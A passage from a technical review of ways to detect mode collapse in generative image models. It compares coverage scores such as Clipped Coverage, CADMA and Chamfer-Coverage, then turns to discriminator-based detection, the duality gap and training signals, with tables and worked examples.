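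### Dropping nine modes out of ten

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) builds a benchmark from checks of this kind, most of them from earlier papers. Its check for missing modes repeats the test by Naeem and colleagues in which nine of ten Gaussian modes disappear, either one at a time or by shrinking simultaneously. In the benchmark's version, the real and "generated" sets have 1,000 points each, in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions.

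To pass, a score must fall by at least 0.2 overall. It must also have fallen by 0.1 halfway through the removal if the modes disappear one at a time, or 95% of the way through if they shrink together. A separate criterion requires the score to start within 0.05 of 1, since the two distributions are identical before any modes are removed. The table shows how six scores did.

| Score | Main difference from recall | Falls when modes go one at a time | Falls when nine shrink together | Starts near 1 |
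|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | – | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage | Balls around real points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric recall | Takes the lower of recall and coverage | Yes | No | No |
| Probabilistic recall | Points near the edge of a ball count for less | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recall cover | A real point's ball must hold several generated points | No | Yes | Yes |
| β-recall | Uses regions that hold growing shares of the generated data | No | No | No |

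Only coverage passed every test in this table, but the criteria are lenient. When the nine modes have lost 95% of their points, the overlap with the real data is about 0.15, yet a coverage score of 0.9 would still pass.

The whole benchmark has 30 criteria for scores that measure variety. Coverage and recall cover did best, but each met only 13. Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current scores for realism and variety are flawed, and they advise against using any of them to decide whether a single generator is good, as opposed to which of several is best.

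Some of the failures matter a great deal for finding missing modes. In one check, two Gaussians are 6 standard deviations apart in one dimension and identical in up to 1,000 others. They hardly overlap, so every score should be close to zero, but none passed the check. Two random points are typically about 44.7 apart in the 1,000 shared dimensions, and the gap in the remaining dimension raises this to only about 45.1. The largest DINOv2 network produces vectors with 1,536 entries, so a score could easily miss the loss of a mode that differs from the others in a single entry.

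In another check, the data filled two cubes that share 20% of their volume. No score came close to 0.2 with the largest samples, and all of them still depended on sample size above 1,000 points per set.

Other failures matter less for images, such as a score's inability to distinguish whole numbers from decimals. Räisä and colleagues expect the objection that tests on toy data are a poor guide to how a score performs on photographs. They answer that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. They also accept that a flawed score can still be useful.

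### Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Coverage to have a meaningful absolute value. For each real image $i$, they count the generated images $c_i$ in its ball, divide by $k$ and cap the result at 1:

$$\text{raw score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(\frac{c_i}{k},\,1\right)$$

A perfect generator puts $k$ images in each ball on average, but chance gives some balls more and others fewer. The cap removes the surpluses but not the shortfalls, so even a perfect generator has a raw score below 1. With $k = 5$ and large samples of equal size, that score is about 0.75. If half of the generated images lie outside every ball, the raw score is about 0.47, more than half of 0.75.

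Salvy and colleagues calculated this curve exactly for any share of useless images. The curve depends only on $k$ and the two sample sizes, not on the data. They then inverted it, so a raw score of 0.75 becomes 1 and a raw score of 0.47 becomes 0.5. A final score of 0.5 means the generated set covers the real data as well as a set in which half the images are as good as real ones and half are useless.

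This correction also works for missing modes. Suppose a generator omits half of the data, in well-separated modes, and generates the other half twice as often. Half of the balls are empty, and the others have an average raw score of 0.94. The overall raw score is again 0.47, so Clipped Coverage is 0.5, as it should be. In the earlier example with nine modes at half their proper rate, Clipped Coverage would be about 0.57, close to the overlap of 0.55.

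Salvy and colleagues tested Clipped Coverage by gradually replacing CIFAR-10 photographs with images of random noise. It was the only coverage score they tried that fell in a straight line. However, it met only 14 of the 30 criteria on the benchmark of Räisä and colleagues. Two of the failures were narrow, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 against the required 0.95.

Salvy and colleagues dispute two more failures, both in a check with five real modes and a generated set that grows from one mode to ten, five of them invented. The benchmark requires the score to stay high once all five real modes are present. But the generated set always has 1,000 points, so half of them end up in the invented modes instead of the real ones, and a score that measures frequencies should fall. Ordinary coverage failed the same check. With five neighbours, its expected value falls from 0.97 to 0.87, almost exactly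 the 0.1 drop that the benchmark allows.

### What a calibrated score still mixes together

On CIFAR-10 and on faces, the best generators that Salvy and colleagues tested had a Clipped Coverage of only about 0.4. A GAN trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays scored 0.03. Salvy and colleagues reasonably read this as a clear sign that the GAN is not fit for use, but it is not clear evidence of missing modes. If the GAN made every kind of X-ray but left the same faint artefact in each, its images could lie just outside the balls around the real images, and the score would be equally low.

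They also tested whether the score detects a rare missing mode. They took eight CIFAR-10 classes and added trucks to the real set only. They report that Clipped Coverage fell even when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set, which would be a quarter of one photograph in a set of about 20,000. The experiment went up to 2,500 trucks, so they probably wrote fractions as percentages, which would make the correct figure 0.125%, or 25 trucks.

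Losing 25 trucks should lower the score by only about 0.001. When Salvy and colleagues repeated an ImageNet test with ten different sets of 50,000 images, the score's standard deviation was as high as 0.008. Losing the trucks is therefore detectable only if the other images stay the same. Someone testing a real generator has no otherwise identical set with the trucks included to compare with.

Clipped Coverage can also rise when variety falls. Salvy and colleagues tested a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms at three levels of truncation, which makes images more typical. Only strong truncation lowered the score. Moderate truncation raised it because more images fell in the dense regions of the real data, where balls had been only partly full, and this outweighed any losses at the edges.

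### One generated image for each real one

Ordinary coverage is too generous because a single generated image can lie in the balls of many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) prevents this by pairing images. A real and a generated image may form a pair only if the generated one lies in the real one's ball, and each image may belong to only one pair. An algorithm then finds the largest possible number of pairs, adding only about 1% to the computing time.

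Suppose there are $N$ images of each kind. Let $N_{\text{cov}}$ be the number of real images whose balls contain a generated image, $M_{\text{cov}}$ the number of generated images that lie in at least one ball, and $N_{\text{pair}}$ the number of pairs. The three scores are

$$\text{paired coverage} = \frac{N_{\text{pair}}}{N}, \qquad \text{dropping} = \frac{N_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{pair}}}{N}, \qquad \text{collapse} = \frac{M_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{pair}}}{N}$$

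We can apply them to the six real points used earlier (0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12) with $k = 1$. Every ball then has a radius of 1.

| Generated points | Ordinary coverage | Paired coverage | Dropping | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 1.9, 2.1, 11 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the generator produces no points near the cluster at 10, 11 and 12, yet dropping is 0. Dropping counts only real points that have a generated point nearby but no partner. The three real points in the missing cluster have no generated point nearby, so they lower paired coverage instead. Collapse is 0.5 because six generated points crowd around three real ones, leaving three of the six without a partner.

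In the second row, the generated point at 11 covers three real points but can be paired with only one of them. Paired coverage is therefore 0.67, which equals the overlap between the two distributions.

*CADMA* uses "dropping" for a mode that is under-represented, though researchers usually use it for a mode the generator never makes. It uses "mode collapse" for too many generated images in one place, though the term usually means any loss of variety. The paper notes the difference in a footnote. The relevant measure for missing modes is the share of real images with nothing nearby, which is 1 minus paired coverage minus dropping.

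### Measuring the errors

*CADMA* compares its score with eight others in four experiments. Two experiments move images from most modes into a single one, first with seven Gaussians and then with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The other two replace some of the generated data with outliers. The table gives the average distance between each score and the correct value.

| Score | Gaussians, modes shrink | Gaussians, outliers | CIFAR-10, classes shrink | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
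|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

By this standard, Clipped Coverage and CADMA are clearly more accurate than the older scores. Part of recall's error comes from its definition, because recall measures only extent. The difference between 0.027 and 0.035 is too small to show which of the two newer scores is better, especially because CADMA's developers used CIFAR-10 to help choose its setting of 70 neighbours.

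CADMA's developers then applied it to 25,000 images from a StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10 and looked at examples of each fault. The generator made too many red cars and too few bat-like aircraft and ostrich-like birds. For some real photographs of old-style aircraft and roosters, the developers found no similar generated images. This list is more useful to someone developing a generator than a single score, but people had to look at the photographs to compile it.

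With 70 neighbours, a perfect generator almost never leaves a ball empty by chance, so an empty ball is better evidence of a gap than it is with five. But CADMA caps every radius at the average to limit the effect of outliers, so an unusual photograph with few neighbours gets a smaller ball, which could be empty by chance. Comparing two sets of real photographs would show how often this happens with photographs of old aircraft.

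Large neighbourhoods also make small modes harder to detect. To be detected, a mode now needs about 71 images in the reference sample instead of six, unless the cap shrinks the neighbourhoods enough.

Even paired coverage depends partly on how many generated images fall inside the balls, not only on how varied they are. *CADMA* includes results for the two versions of the diffusion model DiT that Stein and colleagues had compared. Paired coverage rose from 0.786 under weak guidance to 0.826 under strong guidance, although the images were less varied. About 17% of the generated images lay outside every ball under weak guidance, compared with only 3% under strong guidance, so more images were available to form pairs. The collapse score correctly indicated the loss of variety, rising from 0.042 to 0.145.

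### Distances instead of balls

A ball gives a yes-or-no answer: an image just inside the edge counts as much as one at the centre. *The Fault in Our Metrics* proposes measuring distances directly. Its Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one,

$$\text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j \lVert r_i - g_j \rVert$$

and lower values are better. Chamfer-Fidelity swaps the two sets and measures how far generated images are from real ones. Both can also use the average distance to several neighbours.

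The paper argues against using balls with an example of two pentagons. The real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated data are the centre and the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees. With $k = 1$, recall and coverage are perfect, although no real point coincides with a generated one. The Fréchet distance is also zero, because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

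The cause is the generated point in the centre. The ball around each real corner has a radius of 1.18, so it contains the centre, and the ball around the centre contains every real corner. Pairing would not help, because each real corner also has two corners of the larger pentagon inside its ball. The Chamfer-Coverage is 0.66, the distance from a real corner to the nearest corner of the larger pentagon.

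*The Fault in Our Metrics* takes this non-zero distance as proof that its own score gives the right answer. But two random samples from the same distribution would also have a non-zero distance, since their points would almost never coincide. The example shows that balls can be too large, but not that the Chamfer distance can tell a good generator from a bad one.

Stronger evidence comes from removing classes of ImageNet photographs. The reference sample was 10,000 photographs from all 1,000 classes, and 50,000 other real photographs were used in place of generated images.

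| Classes in the "generated" set | Recall ($k = 3$) | Chamfer-Coverage ($k = 3$) | Chamfer-Fidelity ($k = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 10.09 | 11.21 |
| 500 | 0.558 | 11.23 | 11.19 |
| 250 | 0.454 | 12.11 | 11.20 |
| 100 | 0.362 | 12.99 | 11.15 |

Both variety scores, recall and Chamfer-Coverage, got worse as classes were removed. With nine in ten classes missing, recall had fallen only to 0.36, about half its starting value. Another test kept all the classes but drew 90% of the images from 100 of them. Recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740, while Chamfer-Coverage correctly worsened to 11.14.

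### Limits of the Chamfer distance

Chamfer-Coverage has no fixed scale. Scores depend on the feature extractor, so a value of 12 can't be interpreted without another score for comparison. They also depend on the number of generated images. With one neighbour, real ImageNet photographs used in place of generated images scored 10.57 for a set of 10,000 and 9.56 for a set of 50,000. *The Fault in Our Metrics* presents this as an advantage, because a denser set does cover the data better. It is a drawback for testing a generator, because the score changes with sample size even when the generator stays the same. Users can therefore compare only scores from samples of equal size.

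Poor image quality also raises Chamfer-Coverage. Another experiment compared 5,000 ImageNet photographs with increasingly noisy copies of themselves. No photograph was missing, but Chamfer-Coverage rose from 8.74 to 10.30, a larger increase than removing half of the ImageNet classes caused. Chamfer-Fidelity helps tell the two problems apart because it rose with the noise but stayed flat when classes were removed.

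A generated point that lands near a missing cluster, but outside it, can also improve the score. For the six real points, a generator that only makes points in the first cluster has a Chamfer-Coverage of 4.5. If we replace its point at 1.5 with a stray point at 7, the score improves to 2.05, although the generator still makes nothing in the second cluster. Recall has a similar weakness, but ordinary coverage does not.

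### The number of neighbours

Scores based on balls rise with the number of neighbours $k$, because the balls get larger. *The Fault in Our Metrics* measured this using Inception features of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a generator that builds on diffusion models but makes an image in one step. The fourth column below, which is not from the paper, gives the coverage expected of a perfect generator, $1 - 1/2^k$.

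| $k$ | Recall | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect generator | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.65 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 11.17 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 11.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.37 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.24 |

Coverage does not distinguish iMF-XL/2 from a perfect generator at any value of $k$. This is more worrying than the rise in coverage from 0.50 to 1.00, which the paper treats as a sign that the score is unreliable. A perfect generator's coverage would rise in the same way, so users can predict the change and allow for it.

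Chamfer-Coverage barely distinguished iMF-XL/2 from real photographs. With one neighbour, the generator scored 10.65 and an equal number of real photographs scored 10.57. Recall showed a clearer gap, with 0.44 for the generator and 0.52 for the photographs. Either the generator covers ImageNet almost perfectly or Inception's features do not capture what it lacks. The DINOv2 results suggest the second explanation, because several other generators score noticeably better than iMF-XL/2 with DINOv2 features.

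Clipped Coverage and CADMA depend less on $k$, but still depend on it. Clipped Coverage stayed fairly stable in a test on generated faces. On CIFAR-10, CADMA's score was stable for $k$ between 40 and 80, but too low for small $k$ even when the two sets had the same distribution. CADMA's developers used $k = 20$ for ImageNet, so even a perfect generator might have scored below 1 there.

### Current generators on ImageNet

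The largest comparison in *The Fault in Our Metrics* uses 100,000 images from each generator and 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The features come from the largest DINOv2 network, which makes differences between generators easier to see. The table below shows some of the results. The paper multiplies the Chamfer distances by 100, and those in the table use one neighbour.

| Generator | Type | Parameters (millions) | FID | Recall ($k=1$) | Recall ($k=3$) | Chamfer-Coverage |
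|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 112 | 6.67 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 70.67 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 166 | 2.09 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 62.56 |
| IMM | One step | 675 | 8.11 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 59.99 |
| Drifting-B | One step | 133 | 1.44 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 58.11 |
| iMF-M/2 | One step | 174 | 2.09 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 56.65 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion, 250 steps | 675 | 1.92 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 53.91 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | Flow matching, 250 steps | 675 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 52.25 |

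StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but StyleGAN-XL's Chamfer-Coverage is much worse. CADMA gives a similar result with a smaller sample. About 21% of real photographs had no StyleGAN-XL image nearby, compared with 13% for DiT.

Comparison with iMF-M/2 makes it less likely that the gap between DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL arises because DiT-XL/2 is four times as large or refines each image in 250 steps. iMF-M/2 has about as many parameters as StyleGAN-XL and the same FID, and it also makes an image in one pass, but its Chamfer-Coverage is 56.65. Drifting-B is smaller than StyleGAN-XL and also does better. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model learns without a discriminator. Training pulls each generated image towards real ones and pushes it away from other generated ones, which discourages repeated images.

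These comparisons are consistent with the view that adversarial training reduces variety, but they do not prove it. StyleGAN-XL's images are also less realistic than iMF-M/2's, as measured by Chamfer-Fidelity, and the noise experiment shows that poor quality alone can worsen Chamfer-Coverage.

StyleGAN-XL's recall rises from 0.18 to 0.43 when each ball reaches the third neighbour instead of the first, even though the generator, features and sample sizes stay the same. Recall also depends on the choice of features and the number of images. With three neighbours, iMF-XL/2 has a recall of 0.70 with Inception and 10,000 images, but 0.59 with DINOv2 and 100,000. Published recalls are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same protocol.

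When IMM generates images in a single step, its recall is higher than DiT-XL/2's, but its Chamfer-Coverage is much worse. *The Fault in Our Metrics* attributes the discrepancy to recall, which stray images with large balls may well have raised. But the one-step images are also far less realistic, which would worsen Chamfer-Coverage even if they were just as varied. Because the modes aren't known, we can't tell which measure is more accurate.

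Real photographs give these numbers a more meaningful scale. With the same network but without rescaling the feature vectors, sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real photographs had Chamfer-Coverages of 31.3, 28.2 and 26.8. In the same units, 100,000 images from DiT-XL/2 scored 29.7 and 100,000 from StyleGAN-XL scored 34.5. If both experiments prepared their images in the same way, DiT's images cover ImageNet about as well as 17,000 real photographs would, and StyleGAN-XL's cover it less well than 10,000 would.

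GANs do not always score below diffusion models. On bedroom images, *CADMA* reports a paired coverage of 0.465 for the original StyleGAN and 0.439 for DDPM, an early diffusion model. The best diffusion model reached 0.687, and another GAN scored only 0.109. But StyleGAN's collapse score was more than three times DDPM's, so it concentrated more of its images in the same places.

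## Discriminators and training signals as detectors

Coverage scores can find a gap only if a pretrained network's features separate the missing samples from the generated ones. A discriminator instead learns from the data being tested, and training a GAN also produces a record of losses and network weights. Researchers have looked for signs of mode collapse in the discriminator, the losses and the weights, mostly without labels or a list of modes.

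### Real images that a discriminator can pick out

Che and colleagues wanted to find missing modes in CelebA, whose labels do not describe every kind of face. Their method has four steps:

1. Finish training the GAN and generate a set of images.
2. Train a new discriminator to tell these images from the training photographs, with Gaussian noise added to its inputs.
3. Apply it to real photographs held out of training.
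4. Count the photographs that receive an output close to 1, which means the discriminator is almost certain that they are real.

An ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for images that the generator makes as often as they occur in the data, and 0.95 for images that it makes only 1/19 as often. (The paper's formula for the ideal discriminator has $p_g$ in the numerator, which would give missing modes a value near 0, but the paper's counting rule is correct.) Without the noise, the discriminator could use small flaws in the generated images to separate them perfectly from the real photographs, and every real photograph would count as missing.

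The table gives the number of photographs counted as missing at two noise levels. Che and colleagues' own methods, MDGAN and the regularized GAN, add an encoder and train the generator to reconstruct real images. VAEGAN combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder.

| Generator | Random inputs | Noise 3.5 | Noise 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDGAN | 200 | 74 | 13 |
| Regularized GAN | 100 | 754 | 42 |
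| Regularized GAN | 200 | 3,644 | 391 |
| DCGAN | 100 | 5,463 | 590 |
| VAEGAN | 100 | 9,720 | 5,862 |
| DCGAN | 200 | 17,089 | 15,832 |

A small increase in noise cut the first DCGAN's count by a factor of nine, but VAEGAN's by only 40%. The counts are therefore not absolute measures of how many kinds of face are missing. Comparisons between the six generators are more trustworthy, because their order is the same at both noise levels. But each generator had its own discriminator, and part of any difference may come from how well that discriminator trained.

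Poor images also raise the count. Che and colleagues suspect that this explains VAEGAN's result, and argue that a model with very bad samples can be said to miss most modes. That definition is defensible, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to work on variety or image quality.

The method gives a person photographs to look at, which a single score does not. The photographs that only DCGAN missed included faces in profile and people wearing berets. Two of five people who compared samples from several generators remarked that MDGAN made more faces in profile than the others, which agrees with the count.

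### Judging several samples at once

PacGAN's discriminator receives several images at once, either all real or all generated, and gives one output for the whole group. Lin and colleagues call this packing. They stack the images as channels, so five greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels become one input of 28 by 28 by 5, and only the network's first layer has to grow.

They explain why this helps with an example in which the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator omits the first fifth and spreads its points evenly over the rest. Another covers the whole range, with a density of 0.6 on the first half and 1.4 on the second. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. At a distance of $d$, the best possible discriminator is right with probability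 $(1+d)/2$, which is 60% for either generator.

Now suppose the discriminator receives two points at a time. A pair of real points includes at least one from the first fifth with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and the first generator never produces such a pair. Against the second generator, the best clue is that both points are in the upper half. This happens with probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for real pairs and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for generated pairs, a difference of 0.24.

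| Points per decision | Distance, first fifth omitted | Distance, uneven density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Packing therefore makes a missing region easier to detect than a mild imbalance of the same total size. Lin and colleagues also define mode collapse in a way that distinguishes the two generators. A generator has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-mode collapse if some set of outcomes holds at least a share $\delta$ of the real data but at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the generated data. With $\delta = 0.2$, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0 for the first generator and 0.12 for the second.

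Total variation distance is symmetric, so packing is as sensitive to outputs that should not exist as it is to missing ones. If the real data covered only the range from 0.2 to 1 and the generator covered everything from 0 to 1, the distances would again be 0.20 and 0.36, even though the generator missed nothing. The argument also assumes an ideal discriminator. A real one of limited size can still fail to distinguish a generator with few distinct outputs from the real data.

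Lin and colleagues designed packing to improve training, not to test finished generators. They checked the result by counting planted modes and by running the birthday paradox test on CelebA. For the birthday test, they used batches of 1,024 faces, a majority vote of three judges and four discriminator sizes.

| Relative size of discriminator | Batches with duplicates, DCGAN | Batches with duplicates, packed in pairs |
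|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 0% |
| 16 | 86% | 0% |
| 25 | 65% | 17% |

Packing reduced duplicates at every discriminator size. The packed discriminator was hardly larger than the ordinary one (274,000 parameters compared with 273,000 at the smallest size), so extra capacity does not explain the improvement. Without packing, larger discriminators did not steadily reduce duplicates, although they had in Arora and Zhang's experiment.

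### The duality gap

A GAN is a game between two networks, so one can ask how far each could still improve if the other stood still. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed this as a measure of training progress. With $V$ for the GAN objective, the duality gap is

$$\text{gap}(D,G) = \max_{D'} V(D',G) - \min_{G'} V(D,G')$$

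The first term is the score of the best possible discriminator against the current generator. The second is the score of the current discriminator against the best possible generator. The gap is zero when neither network can improve, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

With ideal networks, the first term equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second term is at most $-\log 4$, because a generator that copied the data distribution would give a $V$ no higher than that. The gap is therefore at least twice the divergence. Grnarova and colleagues halve $V$, so the factor of two does not appear in their bound. If the data are half cats and half dogs and a generator makes perfect cats but no dogs, the gap is at least 0.43. If a generator omits a mode that holds 1% of the data and is otherwise perfect, the lower bound is only 0.007.

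Nobody can search through all possible networks, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate the gap in four steps:

1. Divide the data into three parts and train the GAN on the first.
2. Copy the discriminator and train the copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen generator, using the second part.
3. Copy the generator and train the copy against the frozen discriminator.
4. Calculate both values of $V$ on the third part and subtract.

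They tested this on the ring, the grid and a spiral of 20 Gaussians. The gap went to zero when the GAN learned the distribution. When the generator kept jumping between modes, the gap was large and oscillated. They also trained a GAN on MNIST, and it settled permanently on a single digit. Its gap was flat but not zero, so the level of the curve matters as well as its shape.

The first term, which Grnarova and colleagues call the minimax loss, can be used on its own to test the generator. It requires only real and generated samples. On the planted mixtures, it fell as the generator covered more modes. On natural images, it responded both to dropped classes and to lost variety within a class.

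They also compared four GANs on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives each minimax loss minus the ideal value of −1.39, which is the part of the gap due to the generator.

| GAN | FID | Duality gap | Generator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spectral normalization | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| With spectral normalization and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Without either | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 |
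| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | 1.19 |

All three measures rank the GANs in the same order. But in the third GAN, the generator accounts for only 0.32 of the gap of 2.36. The rest arises because its discriminator is easy to exploit, which is only weak evidence about the variety of the images, so a large gap doesn't prove mode collapse. A small gap also doesn't prove full coverage, since even the best GAN's gap of 0.08 is more than ten times the amount that a missing 1% mode is guaranteed to add.

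### Problems with the estimate

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* that the estimated gap can be close to zero when the true gap is not. The copied networks start from the current weights, and training moves them in the direction that most improves their score. At some points no direction improves the score, although a better network exists a little further away. If the GAN has settled at one of these points, the copies stay there too.

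On the ring and the grid, the original estimate of the gap fell almost to zero both when the GAN had collapsed and when its training had failed altogether. This conflicts with the non-zero gap that Grnarova and colleagues found on MNIST, perhaps because that GAN had stopped at a different kind of point. Sidheekh and colleagues added small random numbers to the copies' weights before training them. The gap then stayed above zero for failed GANs and fell close to zero for successful ones. Larger random numbers also raised the gap of a successful GAN and made it vary more between trials. The typical spread of the network's own weights was a suitable size for the random numbers.

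Even a perfect estimate of the duality gap can also be above zero for a GAN that makes good images. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) reports training a GAN on CIFAR-10 until it made good images, then continuing to train only the generator. The generator's loss fell, but the images got worse. The GAN had therefore not been at a Nash equilibrium when its images were good, and its true gap had been above zero. As in the Helvetica scenario, a generator can lower its loss by collapsing when the discriminator is fixed.

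They propose letting the discriminator respond before the new generator receives its score. The proximal duality gap replaces $V$ in the second term with

$$V^\lambda(D,G) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(\tilde D,G) - \lambda\,\lVert \tilde D - D \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde D$ is the adjusted discriminator and $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving away from the current one. A generator that switches to a single image now gains less, because the discriminator can learn to reject that image. With a very large $\lambda$, the discriminator cannot move and the measure becomes the ordinary duality gap. The user has to choose a value in between.

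### Testing the distribution of pixel values

Gong, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Generated Distributions in GANs to Penalize Mode Collapse*, add a statistical test to training instead of changing the discriminator. They divide the range of pixel values, 0 to 255, into 51 intervals and count how many real values fall into each. For every batch of generated images, they then calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

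$$D_{\text{KS}} = \sup_x \big| F_b(x) - P_{\text{data}}(x) \big|$$

where $F_b(x)$ is the share of values in the batch that are at most $x$, and $P_{\text{data}}(x)$ is the same share in the real data. The statistic is the largest difference between the two. They add a tenth of it to the generator's loss, so training pushes the generator towards the right distribution of values.

On Stacked MNIST, adding the penalty raised the number of triples from 24 to 1,000. The penalty helps in training, but the statistic is a weak detector because it tests each pixel separately and averages the results, ignoring how pixels combine. Suppose that images have only two pixels, each black or white, and that all four combinations are equally common in the data. A generator that makes only the all-black and all-white images, equally often, misses half of the modes, but each pixel is still black half of the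 time, so the expected distributions match exactly.

Rare modes are also hard to detect. Omitting a mode with a 1% share can change the statistic's true value by at most 0.01, while chance alone gives a perfect generator a value of about 0.1 in a batch of 64.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator could detect a lack of variety. They gave it batches of 128 real images that all showed the same triple of digits. This type of network can detect repetition across a batch because it uses batch normalization, which adjusts each image's activations by the mean and variance of the whole batch. The ordinary GAN's discriminator gave these batches an average score of 0.78, so it still rated them as real. With their penalty, the average fell to 0.23.

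They warn against reading more into low values. Unrolling gave the lowest average, 0.02, but its generator produced only 742 triples, compared with 1,000 for their own method. The check also needs labels to assemble the batches of identical triples.

### Loss curves

Loss curves take no extra work to record, and some researchers use them as a warning of mode collapse. Barsha and Eberle (2024), in *Mode Collapse Detection Strategies in Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs on credit-card transactions and stopped training if the generator's loss rose while the discriminator's fell. They reason that this pattern means the discriminator has become too good at recognizing a narrow range of samples. *A Survey on Training Challenges in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Saad, O'Reilly and Rehmani, 2022), which covers medical images, also treats a generator loss that fails to settle as a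 sign of mode collapse.

Sidheekh and colleagues' experiments on the ring contradict the alarm rule. In a successful run, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the GAN collapsed and when training diverged, so the alarm could have stopped a healthy GAN. When Sidheekh and colleagues trained a WGAN on CIFAR-10, however, the generator's loss fell and the discriminator's rose in the successful run.

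A rising or falling loss can mean different things in different types of GAN. A sudden change may still be a good reason to inspect samples or calculate a better measure. Barsha and Eberle combine the losses with other checks because they consider no single measure reliable.

### Norms of the network weights

A network's weights can also change abruptly when a GAN collapses. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Earlier researchers had found that the spectral norms of a discriminator's weight matrices behave abnormally during collapse. Grnarova and colleagues tracked these norms in both networks of a Progressive GAN trained on faces, and found that their trend was similar to that of the duality gap.

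Rangwani, Jaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization*, found that a generator can collapse on rare classes while the discriminator's norms look normal throughout. They trained GANs that take the class as an input on datasets where some classes are much rarer than others. In the most extreme version of CIFAR-10, the most common class had 5,000 images and the rarest had five. The generator often ended up producing a single pattern for a rare class, while the common classes remained varied.

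Rangwani and colleagues found a signal of class collapse in the generator. After batch normalization, each layer of the generator multiplies its features by a list of numbers, called gains, specific to the requested class. The researchers cut each class's list of gains into equal groups, stacked the groups as the rows of a matrix and calculated its spectral norm. When a rare class collapsed, its norm rose sharply.

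Grouping makes the norm sensitive to repetition among the gains. For example, the lists (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1) have the same length as vectors. Grouped into two rows of two, the first list has identical rows and a spectral norm of 2, while the second has perpendicular rows and a spectral norm of about 1.41.

They then added a penalty on these norms to the generator's loss. When the most common CIFAR-10 class had a hundred times as many training images as the rarest, the penalty improved BigGAN's FID from 19.55 to 12.03. This suggests that growing norms contribute to the problem and are not just a symptom, although FID does not measure only variety. A low norm does not guarantee a good generator. In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) reports that on large datasets the penalty led generators to confuse classes.

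Unlike the duality gap, this signal can identify which class has collapsed. But it depends on class labels, because the generator has separate gains only for the classes that people defined. So it would not help with an ordinary GAN trained on unlabelled faces.

### Choosing when to stop

A developer can use a training signal without knowing what the modes are. Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN on a Gaussian mixture on a surface in three-dimensional space, a set-up known to make unregularized GANs collapse within 50,000 steps. The duality gap was small and stable until about step 40,000, then began to rise. Someone watching the gap would have kept a generator saved between steps 20,000 and 40,000.

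The gap is also useful for data that pretrained networks handle poorly. On simulated maps of matter in the universe, it had a correlation of 0.71 with errors in the power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale. The correlation for FID was 0.34.

Most of the evidence that these signals detect mode collapse comes from data whose modes the experimenters already knew, such as Gaussian mixtures, digits and labelled classes. In the cosmology experiment, a rising gap could have meant missing structures, poor images or a weak discriminator. A developer could see from the curve that something had gone wrong, but to find out what was missing they would need another test, such as looking through the real examples that Che and colleagues' discriminator picks out.

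## Tests that use only the generated samples

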